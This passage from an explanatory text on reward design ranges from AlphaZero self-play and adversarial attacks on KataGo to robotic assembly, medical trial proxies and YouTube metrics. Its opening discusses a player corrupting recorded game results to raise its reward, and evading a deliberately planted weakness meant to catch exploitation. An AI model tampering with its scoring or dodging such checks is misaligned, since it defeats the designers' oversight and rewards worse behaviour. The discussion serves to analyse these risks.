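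An error in the recorded result is a problem if the player can cause it. A random fault that swaps the winner and loser in one game in a thousand, whoever is playing, multiplies every policy's expected return by 0.998 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But suppose two policies have true values of 0.45 and 0.40, and the second can turn some of its losses into recorded wins. If it does so in 5% of its games, its expected return rises by 0.10 to 0.50, and it ranks first. Training would then favour the worse player and encourage it to corrupt more games.

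Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the scoring program separate from the player and letting the player send only a move from a fixed list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggests formal verification, which means proving mathematically that parts of the code behave as intended, but cautions that careful engineering won't catch every bug. It also suggests planting a weakness on purpose and stopping the player if it exploits it. A capable player might recognise the planted weakness and use a different one, so leaving it alone is only limited evidence that the player is safe.

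The result of a game is therefore a perfect reward only for a program that can do nothing except submit legal moves to a correct referee. If the program can also control the computer that runs the referee, the recorded result becomes a proxy for winning, even though the rules and the reward haven't changed. A designer who calls a specification perfect should state what the program can access, and check the claim again whenever the program gets a new tool.

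## Using self-play to supply opponents of the right strength

A program with a correct reward and a closed game still needs an opponent close to its own strength, because it learns little from games it always wins or always loses. AlphaZero gets such an opponent by playing both sides. This method works very well in two-player games, but it can leave weaknesses that only a different kind of opponent exposes.

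### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero one neural network, whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are written θ. For a position s, the network computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p gives a probability for each move and v estimates the result for the player to move. The parameters start out random, so the first games are close to random play. Training then repeats four steps:

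1. Search. The program runs simulations from the current position, guided by p and v, and records the share of simulations that tried each move. Call these shares q.
2. Play. It picks a move at random according to q, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends.
3. Score. The simulator applies the rules to the final position and returns the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
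4. Update. Training adjusts θ to bring v closer to z and p closer to q. The next games use the new parameters.

The update step reduces a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ qₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is a sum over the moves a, and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The third penalises large parameters, which helps keep the network from memorising particular games.

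Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network gives the first a probability of 20%, but the search tries it in 600 of 800 simulations, or 75%. The second term is then 1.26, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If the network predicts a result of 0.1 and the player wins, the first term is 0.81. The update therefore raises both the probability of the first move and the estimated value of the position.

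The loop improves play because the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. Silver and colleagues measured this for AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network had a rating of 3,055 without search, and the full program had 5,185. Learning to imitate the search makes the network stronger, which makes the next search stronger.

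Two copies that always chose the move they rated highest would keep playing the same game. For the first 30 moves of each game, AlphaGo Zero therefore chose moves at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of simulations that had tried each one. The search also mixed 25% random noise into the network's move probabilities at the current position, so that it might try any legal move.

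For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network was stronger at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

### Why a copy stays at a useful level

In a game without draws, the result gives 1 bit of information if the players are equal and 0.47 bits if one of them wins 90% of the time. If one wins 99% of the time, the result gives only 0.08 bits, so about 12 such games provide as much information as one game between equal players.

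A fixed opponent is therefore useful only for a while. It wins every game at first and loses every game once the learner has overtaken it. A designer can replace it with stronger opponents at intervals, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained their adversaries against successive versions of KataGo, but this requires a supply of programs that already play well. Their adversaries also lost almost every game at first, but they could learn from those losses because KataGo's training method teaches the network to predict more than the winner, such as which player will own each point on the board.

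When the learner plays a copy of itself, both sides improve at the same rate, so each wins about half of the decisive games at every stage. The designer doesn't have to measure the learner's strength or find an opponent to match it.

Draws reduce the benefit. If 90% of games are drawn and the rest split evenly, a result carries 0.57 bits instead of one. An even match can also hide an advantage for one side. If the player who moves first always wins, each copy still wins half its games, but anyone who knows who started learns nothing from the result. Even chances make it possible to learn from a result but don't ensure that the program will, since a coin toss also carries one bit.

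### AlphaGo Zero's promotion test

AlphaGo Zero generated its self-play games with the best network so far, which was not always the newest. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best. It took over only if it won more than 55% of them, a margin that Silver and colleagues chose "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

If two networks are equally strong, the share of games that one of them wins has a standard error of

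√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025.

The 55% threshold is 5 percentage points, or two standard errors, above an even score. An equally strong network would pass about 2% of the time. A network with a true win rate of 60% would pass about 98% of the time, but one with a true win rate of 52% would pass only about 10% of the time. The test therefore rejects most small improvements, but training continues from the rejected network, so later versions can build on them.

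AlphaZero dropped the test and always generated games with its latest network. It still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, though other parts of the method had changed too.

A promotion test also compares the new network with only one opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays paper beats one that always plays rock but loses to one that always plays scissors, which in turn loses to the rock program. If training started with the rock program, each new program would pass the test with a perfect score, and the third promotion would bring back the rock program.

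### What a two-player zero-sum game guarantees

Let J(π, ρ) be the expected return of policy π against an opponent with policy ρ. For every finite two-player zero-sum game, John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

max_π min_ρ J(π, ρ) = min_ρ max_π J(π, ρ) = V,

provided that players may choose their moves at random. On the left, the player chooses a policy first and the opponent finds the best reply to it. On the right, the opponent has to choose first. The two are equal, so there is a policy that earns at least V on average against any opponent, even one who knows the policy in advance. No policy can guarantee more. If the players take each side equally often, V is zero.

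In rock-paper-scissors, the policy with this guarantee plays each option a third of the time. In chess and Go, where both players see the whole board, a policy can have the same guarantee while always playing one well-chosen move in each position.

A policy's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent can win against it beyond the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can win one point every round by playing paper. If the players alternate sides and no opponent can do better than break even against a policy, then no other policy has a better worst-case result. A copy of the policy can therefore replace every other opponent in training, as long as training finds a policy that beats the copy whenever one exists.

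A program that trains against only its latest copy may cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. One remedy is to look for the best reply to the average of all earlier policies. In a two-player zero-sum game, this average provably approaches an unexploitable policy. Wang and colleagues point out that such proofs cover idealised forms of self-play. A real program tries only some of the possible replies, and its network only approximates the best one.

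### More players, or partners

The guarantee fails with three players, even if the rewards add up to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one point. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against two others who do the same. But if the other two agree to always show the same face, the random player differs from them half the time and loses an average of one point per round.

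Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres, has the same problem on a larger scale. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned a version without negotiation entirely through self-play. DORA became superhuman in the two-player game. In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA did no better than average against six programs trained on human games, and one human-trained program lost badly against six copies of DORA. DORA had learned to play in a way that worked among its copies but differed greatly from how people play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that keeps self-play closer to human play by penalising departures from a policy that imitates people.

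Self-play can also fail when the players are partners. If two players win whenever they both choose left or both choose right, one training run may settle on left and another on right. The two resulting programs will lose every time they play together, even though each always wins with a copy of itself. This can't happen to two unexploitable policies in a two-player zero-sum game, because each policy's guaranteed average result holds against any opponent.

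The card game Hanabi shows the effect. The players share a score of up to 25 and can see everyone's cards except their own, so they must give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes two programs that learn to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", which a stranger would have no way of knowing. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a self-play program scored 23.99 with itself but 20.99 with programs that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Other-Play randomly relabels things such as the colours during training so that partners can't rely on arbitrary codes. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), programs trained with Other-Play scored higher with people than ordinary self-play programs did.

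Some self-play programs do cooperate well with partners they did not train with. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports one that scored about as well with independently trained versions of itself as with its own copy. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) partly explains when self-play carries over to new players. The game should be close to a set of separate two-player games, each with a fixed total reward. A tiny version of Hanabi is far from this, and 30 separate training runs on it produced conventions that did not always match.

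The programs did poorly in these games because they had practised with partners and opponents unlike those they later met. The reward was still correct, since Hanabi's score falls when partners misunderstand each other and Diplomacy's result records that DORA failed to win.

### The cyclic attacks on KataGo

Self-play left KataGo with weaknesses even in Go, where it should work best because the game has two players and a zero-sum result. Wang and colleagues first beat KataGo with a pass-adversary, which relied on a scoring rule. After blocking that attack, they trained a new adversary that beat the repaired program, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

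The cyclic adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and the adversary captures it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo with ten million simulations per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

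The adversary's 72% win rate against KataGo is an average return of 0.44. An unexploitable program would hold every opponent to an average of zero or less over games with alternating colours, so KataGo was far from unexploitable. Yet the adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. These real Go players form a rock-paper-scissors cycle that a rating based on ordinary games would never reveal.

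The learning was at fault, because KataGo received the correct reward of −1 for each loss. Its stones really were captured, so there was no dispute about dead stones like the one over the pass-adversary. More search helped less than one might expect, probably because the network misjudged the ring in most of the positions the search reached, so its errors did not cancel out.

Self-play gave KataGo little chance to correct its mistake of treating a vulnerable ring of stones as safe. A copy with the same flaw is unlikely to surround the ring, so few games end in its capture. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found the easy exploits, but the cyclic attack was simple enough for human experts to learn and use against several strong Go programs.

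### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer set some self-play games to start from positions that contained such rings, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a per cent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but the researchers could train new ones that could beat it.

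They then ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the current program and the program then learned to beat the adversary. When the program was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The final version beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds but was still vulnerable to new ones.

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
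|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the superko rule. Training the last adversary in the table took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. The defences did make some attacks less successful when KataGo searched longer.

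For a third test, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to cyclic attacks. This made the old network design an unlikely cause and left self-play as a leading possible cause, since practice against an identical opponent offers little variety. But lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. The program in the nine-round experiment saw many rings in training and learned to defend against particular ones, but it didn't learn what they had in common. It still failed when their size or contents changed in ways that a human player would find trivial.

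### Missed wins in Connect Four and Chomp

Nobody knows perfect play in Go, but a computer can calculate it for some smaller games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on two such games and checked each move against an exact solver.

One game was Connect Four, which the first player can always win. The other was Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The first player can always win at Chomp too, but nobody knows a simple winning strategy for most rectangular boards.

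Kong and colleagues also trained versions with an extra term in the loss that steered the network towards the solver's best moves. The reward, the search and the network stayed the same.

| Game and training | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake | Randomly generated positions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, with solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
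| Chomp 9×10, self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four figures somewhat overstate the failure. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so it counts a slower winning move as a mistake, even though both earn the same reward. But some errors were real, as in one published game where the program opened near the edge instead of in the centre, which turned a certain win into a loss against perfect play.

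On square Chomp boards, the same self-play method found the winning plan in the games that Kong and colleagues published. The first player removes everything except the top row and the left column, which have equal lengths, and then copies each move the opponent makes in one of them by making the same move in the other. The method failed on boards without this symmetry.

The value network also learns errors from the results of games between imperfect players. Kong and colleagues found 814 positions in the Connect Four self-play games where the player to move should have lost, but in 117 of them that player won because the opponent made a mistake. The simulator recorded these wins correctly, and training then used them as evidence that the positions were good. A stronger opponent would have punished the error, but a copy of the player may have the same weakness.

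The improvement in Chomp shows that the network could represent much better play than self-play had taught it. But training was short, with 7,000 self-play games for each Chomp program and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with tens of millions for AlphaZero in chess. The study therefore doesn't show that self-play would still miss these moves after much longer training.

### Nim and the limits of the network

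Nim has a simple exact solution that is hard for neural networks to learn. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. You can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary. The columns contain two, two and four ones, so the player to move is losing. If there were also a heap of 9, the player to move could win by taking all of it, which would leave the opponent in that losing position.

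Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the network distinguished winning positions from losing ones with about 90% accuracy. With six, its accuracy was a little over 60%, and with seven it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the seven-heap starting position, the program identified none of the three winning moves after more than four million simulations.

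A network usually learns from partial patterns. In chess, an extra queen is a good sign even if part of the board is hidden. In Nim, changing a single heap can reverse the result, so seeing all but one of the heaps may give no clue to who is winning. Self-play adds a wrong example whenever a player wins from a position that should be lost, and even a modest number of these can make a rule that depends on every heap very hard to learn.

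Two further experiments helped Zhou and Riis find the cause. They first replaced the network with tables that stored a separate estimate for every position in the five-heap game. The tables chose the right move about twice as often as the network, though they were no better at predicting the winner. Zhou and Riis then changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy was now just to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. Both experiments used the same training method and win-or-loss reward as before, so the main fault was in what the network could learn.

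Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. Their five-heap program gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. But if an opponent began by taking two counters from the heap of 7, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the program gave a losing reply a probability of 97.4%, and four million simulations did not correct the mistake. The program would rarely meet this position in self-play, because its opponent is a copy that nearly always opens with the winning move.

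A reward for winning from the starting position gives no credit for good moves in positions that never arise during training. A designer who wants correct play everywhere should therefore start training games from a wide range of positions. If the aim is only to win normal games, a missed move matters when some opponent can bring about the position.

### Hidden information in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in any of more than 10³³ ways, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Each piece's identity stays hidden until it meets an opposing piece in battle. The reward is still exact because the simulator tracks every piece and checks whether someone has won.

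Hidden information makes learning harder. A program that always hid its flag in the same corner would be easy to beat, so good players vary their choices and sometimes bluff. How well a bluff works depends on how often the player also makes the same move with a strong piece. Two copies can therefore keep adapting to each other's habits until they return to strategies they had already abandoned, as in rock-paper-scissors.

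Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, introduced Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego from 163 million games of self-play. To keep self-play from going in circles, they began training with large changes to the policy and a strong pull towards random play, then reduced both as training went on. When they reduced the pull too quickly, the program's play lost variety and often became easy to exploit.

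A second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, where the correct answers were available. Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options in each, and adjusts its choice based on the results.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Its training cost a few thousand dollars. DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, played about 34 times as many training games, at a cost estimated at $3 million to $4.5 million, but did not reach the level of the top human players, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

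A similar result followed in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics chips, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These programs show that self-play can succeed with an outcome reward even when players can't see the whole state, but not that the resulting play is unexploitable. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which did not adapt to him, but 20 games are few compared with the number an adversarial program plays in training. Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, even though KataGo was far stronger than any human player.

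## Testing a task outside games for the same features

Few tasks come with a rulebook that settles who won. A designer can still check how many features of a board game another task has, using five questions:

1. Do rules define the result, or does someone have to measure it?
2. Can the designer observe the result, how soon, and how much does chance affect it?
3. What does one trial cost?
4. What can the program affect besides the result?
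5. Does anything keep the task at the right difficulty as the program improves?

The order of these checks matters because, if the measured result isn't what the designer wants, fast and cheap trials only help the program raise the wrong number sooner. The designer can often make up for slow or costly trials by waiting longer or spending more, and difficulty is usually the easiest thing to adjust.

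Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a task is easy to train on to the extent that its solutions are easy to check. Wei gives a similar list of requirements for the check, which should be objective, fast, possible for many solutions at once and closely tied to quality, and should rank solutions by degree. A new diet fails on speed, since anyone can propose one in a moment but finding out whether it helps people takes years. The list covers only the check, so it leaves out side effects and difficulty, the subjects of the last two questions above.

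| Question | Chess | Robotic assembly | Medical treatment | Video recommendation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined or measured? | Defined | Measured, against a written tolerance | Death is clear, health less so | Clicks are clear, value to the viewer is not | Test scores are clear, understanding is not |
| How soon, and how much chance? | End of the game, little chance beyond the players' choices | Seconds, little chance | Months or years, a lot of chance | Seconds for a click, months for value | Months or years, a lot of chance |
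| Cost of one trial | About 4 seconds on one chip | Almost nothing in simulation, more on a robot | A patient's treatment and any harm it does | Very little | Weeks of a pupil's time |
| What else can the program affect? | Nothing, if it can only submit legal moves | Damage to parts, wear on the robot | Side effects, length of stay | Viewers' habits and beliefs, what creators make | Motivation, subjects the test leaves out |
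| What sets the difficulty? | Self-play | Choice of starting position | Nothing, since patients arrive as they are | Nothing | Choice of exercises |

### A robot rewarded for finished assemblies

Robotic assembly comes closest to chess, at least in a simulator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a test board with 20 parts to fit, including gears, pegs, electrical connectors and nuts. Some are only 4 mm across. Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, trained a single policy to fit all 20 with a simulated robot arm. They took AlphaGo Zero as their model and asked whether a robot could also learn from success alone. The reward at each step is

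r = r_success − c(‖a‖² + ‖q̇‖² + ‖τ‖²).

The first term is 1 when the part comes within 1 mm of its assembled position, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. The rest penalizes large commands a, fast joint movements q̇ and high joint torques τ. Apart from these penalties, this is an outcome reward, because the robot gets nothing for moving the part closer.

An assembly has no opponent, so self-play can't set the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues varied the starting position instead. They stored a large bank of starting states, from parts lying loose to parts already halfway in, and tracked the policy's recent success rate p from each one. Training picks a state with probability proportional to

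ε + √(p(1 − p)),

where the small constant ε keeps every state in use. The square root is 0.5 for a state the policy solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 99% of the time. Training therefore uses the half-solved state about five times as often, and each attempt from it carries close to one bit of information, like a game between equal players.

The bank of states comes from *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* by Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026). They made nearly finished assemblies by putting a part in its final place and dislodging it with small random forces. Their policies learned each task backwards, succeeding first from nearly finished states and later from states with the part lying on the table. This works only because the designer can place the robot and the parts anywhere in a simulator.

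The AlphaNIST policy succeeded in 98.2% of training attempts. It practised in about 64,000 copies of the simulator at once, totalling roughly 65 years of robot time, and used 410 chip-hours. Twenty separate policies, each trained on one part, had an average success rate of 81.4% and used 39 times as much computing in total. The policies for three of the smallest parts almost never succeeded from a random start, mainly because those parts are hard to pick up.

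Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to fit several parts in one attempt, and gave the success reward only once every part was in place. The success rate fell from 99% with one part to 84% with ten, which is about the chance of ten independent attempts all succeeding if each succeeds 98.3% of the time. Nobody specified the order of the parts, and in one run the robot fetched a USB connector from a far corner, left it nearby, fitted a rod, and then came back to insert the connector.

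When Zhang and colleagues added small rewards at every step for keeping the gripper near the part and for turning the part the right way, the shared policy's success rate dropped from 98.2% to 17.8%. The gap narrowed with four times as many simulators, to 97.4% without the added rewards and 77.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added rewards favoured different partial solutions for different parts.

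Another possible cause is that the hints reward delay. Each had a weight of 0.01, and a 15-second attempt has 375 steps, so a hint that gives its full weight at every step could add up to 3.75 before discounting. Finishing gives a reward of 1 and stops the hints. The safe form of shaping described earlier would avoid this.

### What the assembly reward leaves out

*Robotic Disassembly/Assembly NIST Task board 1 BENCHMARK*, by Kimble, Van Wyk and colleagues, contains NIST's score sheet for the board. The sheet gives each part one point for reaching the board, two for being seated and three for being inserted or threaded. It also includes the completion time and the reliability over 32 trials. AlphaNIST's reward checks only whether the part is less than 1 mm from its final position. A standard M4 nut advances 0.7 mm per turn, so a nut that passes could still need more than one full turn.

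The reward for a single part also doesn't require the robot to let go. The attempt ends as soon as the part is close enough, even if it would spring out when released. The version with several parts partly fixes this, since the gripper has to release one part to work on the next. Neither version checks for damage. The torque penalty discourages force, but a robot that bends a connector pin while inserting the part still receives the reward of 1.

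These omissions matter less than the simulator. Zhang and colleagues report no trials on a real robot, and list errors in perception, delays in control and inaccurate contact physics as things they have yet to test. Related work shows how much these can matter. Yin and colleagues trained policies that succeeded about 90% to 95% of the time in simulation when the program knew every object's exact position. They then trained camera-based versions and ran them on a real arm:

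| Task | Camera-based policy in simulation | Same policy on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 44% | 56% |
| Inserting a drawer | 84% | 15% |

Some of the simulator's scores were too high and others too low, and it ranked the drawer as the easiest task when it was the hardest. A designer who used simulated scores to choose between tasks or policies could choose badly.

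Robots have particular trouble with tight fits. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a real robot inserted a part in all ten attempts with 10 mm of clearance, but in only six of ten with 0.5 mm. Robots have done better on tasks that are narrower in scope. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports that a policy trained on one simulated hexagonal part succeeded 95% of the time across eight new insertion tasks on a real robot.

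A robot can also finish its training in the real world, but then someone has to measure success. *SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) began with policies that scored above 99% in simulation but did only moderately well on a robot. It then trained a second policy on the robot to correct the first, with a reward of 1 when the gripper came within 3 mm and 5 degrees of its goal. After half an hour, the success rate on ten two-part assemblies was 95% to 100%, and industry typically needs at least 95%.

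In AlphaNIST, the simulator provides the part's exact position. Guo and colleagues' reward used the position of the gripper, which indicates success only if the gripper still holds the part correctly. A task with a clear physical result can therefore still need a proxy outside the simulator.

### Noise and delay in medicine

Survival is a clear reward and matters more than almost any other result of treatment, but each patient's survival is only weak evidence about the treatment. Most patients in intensive care would live, or die, whichever of two reasonable treatments they got.

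Suppose that 20% of patients die within 90 days under the usual treatment and 18% under a better one. A trial that compares the two needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82] / (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000

patients in each group. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the treatments are equally good. The number 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance, known as its power, of detecting the improvement if it is real. *Sample size implications of mortality definitions in sepsis* uses the same two standards, but looks for a 20% relative reduction in deaths. From 20%, that means a fall to 16%, which needs only about 1,450 patients per group. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the trial.

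Whether a patient survives carries about 0.7 bits of information, as much as the result of a chess game often does, but only about 0.0005 bits of that reflect which treatment the patient received. Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale, since comparing two opening moves can take 40,000 games. But AlphaZero played 12,000 games, one for each patient in the two groups, in about nine seconds.

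A real trial, UK-ROX, shows how long it can take to enroll 12,000 patients. Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative oxygen therapy in mechanically ventilated critically ill adult patients*, compared two ways of giving oxygen to patients on ventilators. One group received just enough oxygen to keep their blood saturation near 90%, and the other received whatever amount their doctors thought best. The trial enrolled 16,500 patients in 97 intensive care units between May 2021 and November 2024. At that pace, enrolling 12,000 would take about two and a half years, plus 90 days to learn whether the last patients survived.

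In UK-ROX, 35.4% of patients in the low-oxygen group died within 90 days, compared with 34.9% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated death rate was 0.7 percentage points higher with less oxygen, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher. So even a trial of 16,500 patients could not show which approach was better. Skrifvars and Aneman (2025) note in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* that the trial could reliably detect only a change of about 2.5 points or more.

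They also point out that the two groups' treatment differed less than planned. Average blood oxygen saturation differed by only about two percentage points, partly because some patients in the low-oxygen group received more oxygen than the trial intended. Unlike a chess simulator, which always plays the move the program chooses, a hospital may not give the treatment chosen for a patient.

Mega-ROX, a larger trial of a similar question, has enrolled 40,000 patients, according to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, which leads it. Each of these trials compares two settings of one treatment, but a treatment policy would have to choose among many treatments, for many kinds of patient, several times a day.

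### When a quicker measure is wrong

The obvious way to shorten the wait is to reward something that changes sooner. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* does this for the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goal was to reduce deaths, but a patient's survival is known only at the end of the stay, so the program received a penalty at each step equal to the predicted log odds of death. These are 0 at a risk of 50% and about −2.2 at a risk of 10%.

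The program gets feedback much sooner this way, but the total is no longer guaranteed to match whether the patient survives. A patient who spends four steps at a predicted risk of 10% and then dies adds −8.8 to the cost over those steps, while one who spends four steps at 50% and then recovers adds 0. Since a lower cost is better, the patient who died scores better over those steps.

Medicine has a well-known case of a misleading early measure. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and drugs could suppress the extra beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a study, known as CAST, that tested whether suppressing them would help patients live longer. CAST randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, but only if a drug had already suppressed their extra beats.

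Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, raised the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on the placebo, according to the medical digest NEJM Journal Watch. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

If a program had chosen drugs for these patients and been rewarded for reducing extra beats, it would have learned to prescribe encainide and flecainide, and more data would have reinforced that choice. The reward failed because it measured the wrong outcome, not because it was noisy. By the formula above, about 370 patients per group are enough to detect a difference in deaths this large, but no number of heart recordings would have revealed it.

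Extra heartbeats and deaths were correlated in patients who had not taken these drugs. The drugs reduced the extra beats without a matching reduction in the risk of death. A program trained to reduce extra beats would therefore be reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. To rule this out, a designer has to intervene and count the result that matters, rather than measure the correlation more precisely, as CAST did by giving patients the drugs and counting deaths.

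The same caution applies to the trial's own finding. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, notes that CAST enrolled only patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. It argues that doctors have since applied the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Clicks, watch time and stars

Video recommendation has the opposite strengths and weaknesses from medicine. A program can easily run an enormous number of trials and see within seconds whether a viewer clicked. It does worse on the first question, because nobody can directly observe how much a video was worth to a viewer. YouTube's help pages describe long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its goals. The company's own history of the system, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, largely describes replacing one proxy for that goal with another.

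YouTube at first treated a click as a sign that a viewer would like a video. By 2011 it had learned that viewers often clicked on a video and found it wasn't what they expected. In its example, a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising title and gets someone talking about the match in a bedroom. The fan may click through several such videos before finding the footage, and a measure based on clicks counts each one as a success.

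In 2012 YouTube added watch time as a metric, and views immediately fell by 20%. The drop shows how much the two proxies differed. Watch time is also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later wish they had skipped. Beaupré, a YouTube director quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, described a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes, and said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value."

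YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as valuable only if the viewer gave four or five. Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube checks the predictions against some real answers that it kept out of the model's training.

A model can pass such a check and still lead the program that uses it to make bad choices. Suppose 1,000 videos all deserve three stars, and the model's predictions are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of half a star. The highest prediction will be about 4.6 stars. A system that recommends the video with the highest prediction will therefore pick the one the model overrates most. To catch this, the designer has to check the predictions for the recommended videos as well as the average over all videos.

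Even honest ratings that measured viewers' satisfaction perfectly would be a proxy, because satisfaction was never YouTube's only aim. The company notes that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it doesn't want to recommend those videos. It pays people to judge whether videos on such topics are accurate, trains a model to copy their judgements, and demotes videos that score badly. After this began in 2019, US viewers spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

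The recommender also changes what it measures, whereas a chess program can't change the rules of checkmate by playing well. Creators who see that a certain kind of title gets clicks will write more titles like it, and viewers may come to like what they are shown.

### Understanding, and what would have happened otherwise

Teaching has these problems too, along with one that no measuring instrument removes. A tutor wants pupils to understand fractions, for example, and pupils may show that understanding in many ways over many years, such as by explaining the idea to a friend, noticing a mistake in a recipe, or finding algebra easier later. Any test samples only a few of these. A program rewarded for test scores can raise them by drilling pupils on the kinds of question that come up, and the pupils will seem to understand fractions until someone asks a different kind of question.

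More varied tests narrow this gap, but a designer would have to know every sign of understanding to close it. People also disagree about which signs matter most. One teacher may value quick and accurate calculation, and another the ability to say why a method works. Chess avoids this disagreement because its rules define what counts as a win before play begins.

Suppose someone did invent a perfect test of understanding. It would measure what a pupil knows at the end of the course, while the designer may want to know how much the tutor contributed. For each pupil that is the difference

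Y(with tutor) − Y(without tutor),

and only one of the two can ever be observed. Assigning pupils to the tutor at random gives the average difference for a group, but not the difference for any one pupil.

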